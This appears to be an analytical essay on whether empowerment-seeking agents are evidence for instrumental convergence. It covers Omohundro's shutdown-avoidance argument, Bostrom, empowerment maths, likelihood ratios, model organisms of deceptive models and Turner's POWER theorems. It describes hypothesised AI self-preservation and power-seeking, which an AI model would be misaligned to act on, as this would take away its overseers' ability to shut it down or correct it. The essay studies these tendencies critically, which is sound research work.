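# Do empowerment-seeking agents count as evidence for instrumental convergence?

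## Instrumental convergence, empowerment and the objection

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and control over their surroundings. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. Since 2005, researchers have used it as a goal for artificial agents, which tend to keep their options open, approach objects they can move and stay out of traps. The hypothesis predicts similar behaviour from agents with almost any goal. Whether this behaviour supports the hypothesis is an open question, because the designers of these agents built control into the reward.

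An agent in a maze of square cells stands at the closed end of a three-cell corridor that opens onto a crossing. Its reward is the amount of control it has, which is low at the closed end, where it can only stay put or step back. So it walks out to the crossing and stops there. A second agent starts from the same cell but gets its reward for something else, such as reaching a lamp in one of the other passages. Does the first agent's walk give any reason to expect the second agent, or agents with goals nobody has thought of yet, to leave the dead end too?

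The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, which in the maze is the cell where the agent stands. The actions are the moves open to the agent, which in the maze are stepping north, south, east or west, or staying put. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. A pit in the floor of the maze would be an example, and researchers often model death or shutdown in this way.

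### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone saving for a house, money is an instrumental goal, and they might well stop saving if houses were free.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that very different machines would share instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves and acquire resources.

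*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, uses the running example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone has switched it off, so any course of action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard. A robot that can foresee this consequence will try to prevent the shutdown. The argument is interesting because survival is not part of the robot's goal. A similar argument applies to resources, since space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument about the off switch, although "very smart people" continued to dispute it.

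Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that several instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. That these values are useful and that agents will pursue them are separate claims, as Thorstad (2026) insists in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He grants that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. But if its goal extends into the future, the agent will still usually have a reason to survive, because it can then help bring the goal about.

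These reasons are conditional, as Bostrom discusses. An agent can drop an instrumental goal once it stops being useful. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, having less need for it. An agent without cheap technology may spend more on getting extra resources than they are worth.

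Neither list includes control as such. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power plays little explicit part in the two early papers and that later authors added it. For instance, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measures it with a quantity called POWER. Empowerment is an older attempt to measure something similar, from a different field.

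### How empowerment measures control

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, researchers in adaptive systems at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* treats an agent's actions as a message sent and its later observations as the message received, and measures the agent's control by how much of the message gets through.

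The definition takes three steps. It begins with entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has looked at it, measured in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four things has 2. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows some other quantity:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when X is known. If X is an agent's action and Y is what it observes next, then I(X; Y) is how much the observation reveals, on average, about which action the agent took.

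Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always steps north transmits nothing, since its observation is a foregone conclusion, even if three other ways were open to it. Channel capacity, the second step, removes the habits. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

The maximum is over every probability distribution p(x) the sender might use, so capacity depends only on the line, not on what anyone actually sends.

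Empowerment is the capacity of the line that leads from an agent's actions, through the world, back to its own sensors. Let s be the current state, A a sequence of n actions and S′ what the agent observes when the sequence is over. Then

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The number n is the horizon. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) sets out the usual version, in which the agent commits to each whole sequence in advance, without adjusting it later. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences, so the computation required grows quickly as the horizon lengthens.

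In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, the formula shrinks to something one can do on paper. Knowing the actions leaves no doubt about the observation, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). That entropy is greatest when every reachable observation is equally likely, and it is then the logarithm of their number. For N distinguishable outcomes,

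E(s) = log₂ N

An agent whose actions can lead to four distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all its actions lead to the same outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. This is the case for an agent in the pit in the maze floor.

We can now calculate the dead end's empowerment too, assuming that the three other passages from the crossing run straight for at least two cells and that the agent looks two steps ahead.

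| Where the agent stands | Cells it could be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed end of the corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Middle cell | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Last cell before the crossing | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Crossing | 9 | 3.17 bits |

Each step towards the crossing raises the value, so an agent that always moves to the best neighbouring cell will walk straight out. With a horizon of one step, it might not. The values are then 1 bit at the closed end, 1.58 bits in each of the next two cells and 2.32 bits at the crossing, so an agent in the cell next to the closed end gains nothing by moving one cell towards the crossing. An empowerment agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how far ahead its designer lets it look.

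Noise can lower empowerment even when the agent can reach the same outcomes. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp the rest of the time. The agent can reach both outcomes, but its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons were reliable. If each button lights either lamp at random, empowerment is zero, because the agent's choice of button doesn't affect which lamp lights.

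An agent's empowerment depends as much on what it can sense as on what it can do. *Empowerment* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, asks whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two differ only for an agent that can feel its hands as well as see the page. Effects that the agent's own sensors never register don't count towards its empowerment, however large they look to someone else.

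Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum in the formula differs from the one an agent driven by empowerment follows. An empowerment agent, one whose reward or decision rule is its own empowerment, compares the states it could move to and heads for those where empowerment is high. Once at the crossing, it has no reason to go down any of the passages, because its empowerment depends only on having them available.

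### Why its inventors wanted a goal without a task

Engineers who build adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule for scoring situations, for each task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid this and looked to biology for a more general principle. Homeostasis is a general mechanism that keeps variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within bounds, but the set of regulated variables had to evolve separately for each kind of organism. Natural selection also gives an animal little direct guidance, because its feedback comes largely through death and populations are often small. The two 2005 papers therefore proposed that there might be a "local and universal" utility function, which an individual could work out from its immediate surroundings and which would apply to any species or machine.

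Klyubin and colleagues drew the idea of empowerment from varied examples, in all of which they saw a striving towards situations where one could do many different things if one wanted to. For a bacterium that feeds on sugar, a higher concentration means a longer life and more places it could reach. A chimpanzee with high standing in its group has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can take up more activities. In the board game Othello, the discovery of mobility, the number of moves open to a player, was a strategic breakthrough, and players found that more mobility meant a better position on average. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that, as a rule of thumb, someone who does not know what to do should seek status, money, power and control.

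Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by working through how their lives might go with and without it. Salge and colleagues call the underlying consideration preparedness and propose empowerment as a proxy for it.

This reasoning itself treats options as means, valuable in these examples because they may help with mating, spending or winning. The blogger Jacob Cannell explicitly connects empowerment to instrumental convergence. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) calls empowerment the common goal on which nearly all final goals converge, and credits the 2005 work with recognising the principle before Omohundro did.

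The inventors of empowerment built their measure on the assumption that control is useful, without having shown that this holds in general. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment gives artificial agents a motivation that benefits many kinds of goal-directed behaviour, but they add that work on empowerment had not yet settled this. They also name an exception, which is that an agent maximising empowerment will not go to a state with few options, even if someone wants it to.

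### The objection

Several writers treat empowerment agents as a species of power-seeker. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, remark that maximising empowerment often shows itself as power-seeking. Their paper is a theoretical study of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans optimally across all computable environments, and it contains no experiments. It does draw a useful line between power that an agent seeks to secure later reward and power that it seeks from an intrinsic drive to keep its options open. Cannell goes further and draws evidence from such agents. The post lists the feats of agents driven by versions of empowerment, among them moving to the centres of mazes, using keys and escaping predators, and it later speaks of "significant accumulated direct experimental evidence" that the convergence happens fast. (For the mazes it cites *All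 Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, which contains a map of empowerment values and no moving agent.)

One objection to counting empowerment-seeking agents as evidence for instrumental convergence is that control is their final goal, whereas the thesis concerns control as a means to other goals. An agent that leaves a dead end because its designer rewarded it for having options would do so even if the thesis were false and agents that wanted lamps or chess games had no use for extra options. Testing more empowerment agents in more mazes doesn't help, because they all share one final goal and convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals. If the sign of the reward were reversed, the same software would produce agents that stay in dead ends and jump into pits, but no one would take this as evidence that intelligent agents in general avoid control.

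Bostrom's own account of prediction partly supports the argument. One way he describes to predict what a very capable machine will do is to know what goal its designers succeeded in giving it. Another is to reason from convergent instrumental reasons, which can work even for someone who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goals. Anyone who predicts that an empowerment agent will leave the dead end is using the first method, because the prediction relies only on the agent's final goal, which is stated in full as a formula.

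Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent that must choose between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few, when both yield the same short-term reward. They say an agent that cares only about external reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. They intend the example to show what the intrinsic drive adds, but it also shows that the empowerment-seeking agent's choice reveals little about what the reward-driven agent would do. The instrumental convergence thesis requires the reward-driven agent to tend to prefer the region with more options once it looks far enough ahead, and testing this requires examining that agent directly.

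Empowerment agents again differ from agents with other goals when it is time to use what they have gathered. If the lamp hangs at the end of a blind passage, the agent that wants it will go through the crossing, down the passage and into a cell with hardly any options, and stay there. The empowerment agent never makes that last move. One of Cannell's readers raised a similar asymmetry when questioning whether an AI built to maximise a person's empowerment would be good for people, because it would want the person to accumulate resources but not to spend them. Cannell conceded that taking the long view favours saving over spending, but held that over long enough planning horizons the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge on the path that empowerment picks out. The disagreement is over this last claim. If it holds, an empowerment agent is a fair model of how agents with nearly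 any other goal behave early on. But the claim is about those other agents, so observing empowerment agents cannot establish it.

The objection has less force against some of the other behaviour. Survival does not appear in the formula for empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero, and Salge and colleagues note that an agent maximising empowerment will therefore be averse to death. Survival is a means for this agent, which avoids the pit to keep the options it has outside it, much as Omohundro's robot protects its off switch so that it can keep playing chess. Empowerment is thus one final goal that makes self-preservation worthwhile. However, instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of final goals, and an aversion to death is especially unsurprising under this one, because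 the goal is to have options and death removes them all.

An agent's instrumental goal can also become a final goal over time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) calls this intrinsification and presents it as a possibility, not as something observed. If an agent repeatedly finds that more power goes with more reward, it may come to want power for its own sake, as many influential people seem to. Such an agent would have acquired control as a final goal because control had served its other goals, so its behaviour would bear on the thesis. The behaviour of the empowerment agent in the maze does not bear on it in the same way, because that agent had control as its reward from the start.

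## What would count as evidence for instrumental convergence

The case for instrumental convergence is a chain of claims, and an experiment that has no bearing on one of them may still test another. The chain has four links:

- (a) Some states help with many different goals.
- (b) Agents with ordinary goals, meaning goals that do not mention control, therefore go to those states.
- (c) An agent that seeks control will, as a result, avoid traps, survive and gather resources.
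- (d) This behaviour extends to taking power from people.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The crossing in the maze may be a good place from which to reach a lamp, wherever the lamp hangs, but an agent that looks only one step ahead may never go there. Then (a) is true, but (b) is false of that agent. Another agent might gather every unowned resource but leave other people's alone, so (d) would be false even though the rest of the chain holds.

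### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad draws similar distinctions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. His Goal Realization claim, which corresponds to (a), is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. His Goal Pursuit claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. This is close to (b), but (b) adds that agents pursue the states because they are useful. An agent that walked to the crossing out of habit would fit Goal Pursuit but not (b).

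Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that these agents would pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. This is an extreme form of (d), which would be true even of an agent that only locked one operator out of one computer.

Thorstad has no name for (c), but Tarsney suggests a similar idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, namely that many, if not all, of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power-seeking. Staying alive, for example, is useful because it leaves an agent with at least some power to pursue its goals rather than none.

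Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit, which concerns what agents will do, is harder to establish than Goal Realization, which concerns what would help them achieve a goal. Agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others to one of them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The catastrophic version is even harder to establish, since most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for money and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad adds that the usual arguments assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them, which may not be obvious.

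### Comparing two hypotheses

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the support. People often call this rule the likelihood principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* calls it the law of likelihood and uses "likelihood principle" for one of its consequences, that only the ratios matter, regardless of the absolute size of the probabilities.

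Suppose 20 empowerment agents come to a fork where one branch offers many options and the other few, and all 20 take the branch with more options. This was certain to happen whether or not (b) is true, because the agents were rewarded for doing it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and it would be the same with 2,000 agents. If a few had taken the other branch, the experimenter would have looked for a bug in the program rather than doubted (b).

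Now suppose that the 20 are random-goal agents, whose reward functions somebody drew at random and which do not mention control. Sixteen of them take the option-rich branch. One hypothesis is that such agents choose it at a rate of 0.8, and the rival is that options make no difference and the rate is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is

(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

so the result favours the rate of 0.8 by about 47 to 1. (There are 4,845 ways to pick which 16 agents take that branch, but this number multiplies both probabilities and cancels out.) Other results would have given other ratios:

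| Random-goal agents, out of 20, that take the option-rich branch | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 87 to 1 for a rate of 0.5 |
| 13 | 1.4 to 1 for a rate of 0.5 |
| 16 | 47 to 1 for a rate of 0.8 |
| 20 | about 12,000 to 1 for a rate of 0.8 |

A score of 13 out of 20 slightly favours the hypothesis that options make no difference over the hypothesis that the rate is 0.8, even though 13 is a majority. A score of 20 out of 20 would be very strong evidence for instrumental convergence if it came from random-goal agents, although it was no evidence when it came from empowerment agents.

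The calculation assumes that the 20 draws are independent and that the branches differ only in the options they offer. If the experimenter drew a single reward function and trained 20 agents on it, there would be only one draw. If the option-rich branch is also shorter, or is always on the left and the agents tend to turn left, a score of 16 is weak evidence that the options influenced their choices.

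The rate of 0.8 also needs a justification independent of the data. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects to the law of likelihood in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) because anyone who looks for a better-fitting rival hypothesis can easily find one. Here, 0.8 is the rate that best fits 16 out of 20. The hypothesis that each agent was bound to do what it did fits even better, beating a rate of 0.5 by about a million to one, but it is worthless. An experimenter who had predicted only that the rate would be above one half, and who treated every such rate as equally plausible, would get a ratio of about 20 to 1. Strict followers of the law would reject even that figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare only hypotheses that specify exact probabilities, because averaging over several requires judging how plausible each one is. Classical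 statisticians reject the law altogether.

In some experiments, one can calculate beforehand how often agents will choose the branch with more options. Suppose one branch leads to four rooms and the other to a single room. Each agent settles permanently in one room, and the designer draws each room's value independently from the same range. The best room will be among the four in four cases out of five, so agents that always find the best room will take that branch at a rate of 0.8. Observing such perfect agents adds nothing to the calculation. The experiment is informative when the agents are imperfect learners, because they might never discover the better rooms.

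Random-goal agents suit (b) because Tarsney paraphrases the idea behind the thesis in similar terms: an agent whose final goals are chosen at random, and which chooses its means rationally, will more likely than not pursue a convergent goal. One half is therefore the natural dividing line for the share of random-goal agents that do so. The random draw represents ignorance, so it favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of goals. But designers do not choose goals at random, and the rate among random-goal agents may differ from the rate among the agents that people build. Agents with one reward function each also lack conflicts between goals, such as the one that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks.

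### Four jobs for a designed agent

Researchers build agents for several purposes, and the built-in reward does more damage to some of these than to others.

An experiment tests a hypothesis only if its design leaves the answer open. Empowerment agents therefore cannot test (b), which has to be tested on agents with other goals. They can test (c), because (c) is about agents that seek control, and building such an agent only sets up the experiment. The result could still go against (c), since an agent with a horizon of one step may never leave its corridor. A test of (d) also needs people, or stand-ins for them, who have some control that the agent could take away, so a maze with only one agent in it cannot test (d).

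Another purpose is to prove that something is possible. Philosophers of science discuss this in connection with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. A standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two colours stand at random on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the colours have separated, although the agents would have been content in mixed neighbourhoods. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) calls this a how-possibly explanation. The model shows that segregation need not result from racism, but not what caused the segregation of Chicago or Detroit, which would take a how-actually explanation.

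Empowerment agents can support (c) in a similar way. A single agent that avoids the pit, even though its reward does not include survival, is enough to refute the belief that a machine will protect itself only if its designer wrote survival into its goals. But one example is only weak evidence for a thesis about many goals, and the empowerment agent is not an example of (b) at all.

Some toy models do give how-actually explanations. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet. The model is false, but it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that can be used to work out what happens when the other planets are put back. They call such models embedded, and they call models without such a theory, including Schelling's, autonomous. The maze with an empowerment agent is also autonomous. The formula for empowerment comes from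 information theory, but there is no well-confirmed theory of agents that can be used to correct for what the maze leaves out, such as other agents, several goals at once or a world too large to map.

Even the claim that a toy model can prove its result possible is disputed. Many philosophers hold that it does so if the world it describes is credible, roughly as a realistic novel is. Sjölin Wirling replies in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that fiction can be credible and still describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen, and the story is still coherent. Credibility is a guide only for someone with the right background knowledge, which varies with the kind of possibility in question. A running program does not need to be credible to show how it behaves in a particular maze. The difficulty arises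 in drawing conclusions from that program about a robot or AI system that nobody has built.

Running a designed agent can also reveal consequences that are too complex to derive by hand. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020), in *The Computational Philosophy*, defend computer simulation as a philosophical method partly for this reason. One of their examples is a row of cells that each turn on or off depending on their own state and the states of their two neighbours. Under one such rule, Rule 110, a long enough row can run any computer program, which is hard to see from the rule itself.

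They also describe a model in which people try to learn the language of aliens who want to deceive them. With two words, no language develops, as one would expect. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman expected the same with three words. Instead, under one model of learning, the people see through the deception for a while, then the aliens get ahead again, and no one can predict, even in principle, when these changes will happen.

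An empowerment agent with five possible actions has almost ten million different sequences of ten steps. Its behavior is hard to predict in all but very small worlds, so running it is a reasonable way to find out what it will do. This bears mostly on (c). A computer can also help with (a) by calculating how useful each state is for thousands of different goals, but that doesn't require an agent that seeks control. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, a 2000 paper by Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, contrasts two views of simulations in artificial life, as "emergent computational thought experiments" and as realistic copies of the world. Agents in mazes fit the first description. Running them can show what their assumptions imply, but not whether those assumptions are true.

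Finally, a designed agent can serve as a known positive case for checking a detector. Laboratories similarly check a new blood test on samples known to contain the disease, and a positive result there isn't evidence of how common the disease is. Suppose a researcher's program, which flags agents that seem to seek control, flags 18 of 20 empowerment agents and 2 of 20 agents that move at random. A flag is then nine times as likely for a control-seeker as for a random mover. This result is not evidence for any of the four links, but the researcher can now use the program to examine agents that do bear on (b) and (d). The program may still miss the most important cases, because an agent that wants control only as a means will give it up when it uses it, and the program was checked only against agents that never do.

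AI safety researchers build models with a suspected flaw on purpose and call them model organisms. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued for the practice in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They wrote that there was then hardly any strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as models deceiving the people who train them. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it. He says model organisms can also serve as test cases for developers' arguments that an AI system is safe.

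Readers of the 2023 post raised much the same worry as critics of empowerment agents. One commented that experiments "aren't very informative" if they involve any "spoonfeeding", meaning help from the experimenter towards the bad behaviour. Another was somewhat sceptical that such models would be strong evidence of what happens outside experiments, at least in the early stages of the work, but still thought they were a good way to begin.

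### How much designed agents can tell us

The best case for learning from designed agents starts from the idea that a model can be useful even if some of its assumptions are false. Physicists treat planets as perfect spheres and still predict their positions. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that we should ask whether a model's false assumptions undermine its purpose. They add that people who reason without a model also make assumptions, but leave them unwritten, so nobody can check them. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, for example, depends on how far ahead the robot looks and what it knows about its off switch, and anyone who programmed the robot would have to specify both. The philosopher Emily Parke also argues that whether an experiment supports stronger inferences than a simulation, or has a greater capacity to surprise, depends on the case.

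On this view, (c) is worth testing in its own right because it can be combined with (b). If other evidence supports (b), empowerment agents can show which behaviours instrumental convergence involves, including some that nobody thought to predict.

Empowerment agents can even contribute to (a), if researchers look at where the agents end up rather than the fact that they went there. Suppose the maze's three passages are exactly two cells each, and a lamp is placed at random in one of its ten cells. The lamp is on average 1.5 steps from the crossing, where the empowerment agent stops, and 3.3 steps from the closed end of the corridor. The agent's reward did not depend on the lamp, so it did not guarantee that the crossing would be a good place from which to reach it. If the lamp were always at the closed end, the crossing would be a bad place to stop. Repeating this test with many goals and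 surroundings would provide evidence about whether control is useful. Researchers would not need the agent for this, however, because they could compare the cells directly.

The best case against counting empowerment-seeking agents as evidence uses Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's question about a model's purpose. The model falsely assumes that the agent wants control for its own sake. Some false assumptions are harmless, such as treating a planet as perfectly round, which makes little difference to its orbit. But this is the one assumption we can't make if the purpose is to find out whether agents with ordinary goals seek control, because testing that thesis means varying the agent's final goal.

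Besides the reward, the designer chooses the horizon and the sensors, and decides that a dead agent's actions all have the same effect. The agent avoids the pit because of that last decision as much as because of the formula, so even a result in favour of (c) may reflect how the designer chose to represent death. Researchers can partly address this problem by varying these choices and checking whether the behaviour persists.

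## Theorems that connect keeping options open with arbitrary goals

Unlike experiments on empowerment agents, a theorem can cover a large set of goals at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, presents the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do, and later work extended it to other kinds of agent. How much the theorems show about real agents depends largely on how one counts goals.

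An example with three doors illustrates most of the argument. An agent stands in a corridor and has to go through one of the doors, which locks behind it. The first door opens onto a lobby with one room, the second onto a lobby with two, and the third onto a lobby with four. The agent then enters a room off its lobby and stays there permanently, so the seven rooms are absorbing states. Its reward depends only on that room, and each room's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

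| Door | Rooms | Empowerment in the lobby | POWER of the lobby | Share of goals for which the door is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Second | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Third | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 | 4/7 |

The empowerment values are the logarithms of the number of rooms. Each of the seven rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, which gives the shares in the last column.

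An agent that is rewarded for empowerment and compares the lobbies always takes the third door. An agent that has a random goal and knows the layout takes it only about 57% of the time. For the other 43% of goals, taking the third door would permanently prevent the agent from reaching the room it wants most.

The third door is still a good choice for someone who doesn't yet know which room will be best. An agent that always takes it and then picks the best of the four rooms gets an average reward of 4/5, compared with 7/8 for an agent that picks the best of all seven. (If the agent could wait in the corridor, an empowerment agent looking two steps ahead would stay there. After two steps it could be in any of the seven rooms, in any of the three lobbies or still in the corridor, and these 11 places give it 3.46 bits.)

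### POWER and relabelled rewards

To calculate POWER, Turner and colleagues first measure how well an agent can achieve one goal by its optimal value, V*. This is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step the agent has to wait. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The POWER of a state s is then

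POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function and the average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state where the agent already is, since it has no control over that. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a lobby, the best policy is to enter the best room on the next step and collect its reward forever. This is worth γ/(1 − γ) times the room's reward, which cancels the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER, so POWER is the expected reward of the best room. For N independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest is on average N/(N + 1), which gives the values in the table.

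POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded only the room behind the first door, the first lobby would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what happens when the rewards are relabeled, or swapped among the states. Seven different numbers can be assigned to the seven rooms in 5,040 ways. The highest number is behind the first door in 720 of these, behind the second in 1,440 and behind the third in 2,880. These counts are the same for any seven different numbers, so they don't require rewards to be evenly spread.

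A comparison holds for "most" reward functions in this sense if, for every starting set of rewards, at least as many relabellings support it as contradict it. The same definition works for distributions of rewards.

The first main result is that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most distributions. An option here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state in the future. One state has "more options" than another if its options include a copy of the other's, up to a swap of state names. The third lobby has more options than the second because two of its four rooms can stand in for the second lobby's two rooms. In the proof, swapping these two pairs of rooms turns any distribution that gives the second lobby more POWER into one that gives the third lobby more. No two distributions turn into the same one, so at least as many distributions favor the third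 lobby as favor the second.

The second result is that preserving options tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. Then the action leading to the larger part is optimal for at least as many relabellings as the other action. The three doors meet this condition. The result holds at every discount rate, but the tendency can be weak. If each lobby had its own random reward, a completely impatient agent would consider only those rewards and would favour each door for a third of goals.

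Shutdown avoidance follows as a special case. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their average reward over the long run tend not to end up in any given state if they could stay in others instead. If shutdown is the absorbing state behind the first door, another door is better under six goals out of seven. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who survives can reach thousands of other final situations, so avoiding the ghost is better under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

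The argument does not treat shutdown as especially bad. Each room behind the third door is also the wrong place to end up for six goals out of seven. A robot with a random goal probably won't stay in the centre of a room forever, but it may well pass through on its way somewhere else. It can't leave shutdown, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there has to avoid it altogether.

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents seek POWER by definition. One route leads to three final states, and a more direct route leads to two of the same three. With evenly spread rewards, the first route has a POWER of 3/4 and the direct route 2/3, yet the direct route is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because only an agent that prefers the third state has reason to take the longer route.

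### Agents that are not optimal

Learning systems rarely find the optimal policy in a complicated world, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from A to B. If each setting that favours A has n relabelled versions that favour B, and all these versions are distinct, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. An agent that always finds the best room is retargetable in this way from the first door to the third with n = 4, because its highest reward could move to any of four rooms.

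Some very simple decision-makers are retargetable. One that ignores its rewards and picks one of the seven rooms at random meets the condition, and it ends up behind the third door in 4/7 of cases. A decision-maker that always takes the first door is not retargetable. The usefulness of options plays no part in the random picker's choice, so this theorem can support Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will pursue such things, without showing why they do.

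It also matters whether an agent can be retargeted between immediate moves or between eventual outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a player with five possible moves, only one of which avoids death. If the player can be retargeted only between moves, it will tend to choose one of the four that lead to death. If it can be retargeted between eventual outcomes, it will tend to survive, because survival leads to more outcomes.

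Their main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure could not retarget it to another room. A better explorer might find both the key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, and that power-seeking tendencies would therefore appear only once agents were competent enough.

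An agent's knowledge can also change which position gives it more power. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. If an agent has found only one of the four rooms behind the third door, the lobby there has a POWER of 1/2 for that agent, less than the second lobby's 2/3. The agent may therefore avoid the third door even though it leads to more options. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which is about optimal agents.

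Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár examined learned behaviour in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups their result with those of Turner and his co-authors. He reads these results as supporting the pursuit of open options and the avoidance of shutdown, but not the pursuit of power as such. Trained agents raise a further difficulty, because a system trained with a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli agree, and their prediction about advanced systems relies on the speculation that different rewards would train different goals into an agent.

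### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In the three-door example, empowerment and POWER rank the lobbies in the same order, though on different scales. Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit of empowerment but adds less and less POWER, which can never exceed 1. In other cases, the two measures produce different rankings.

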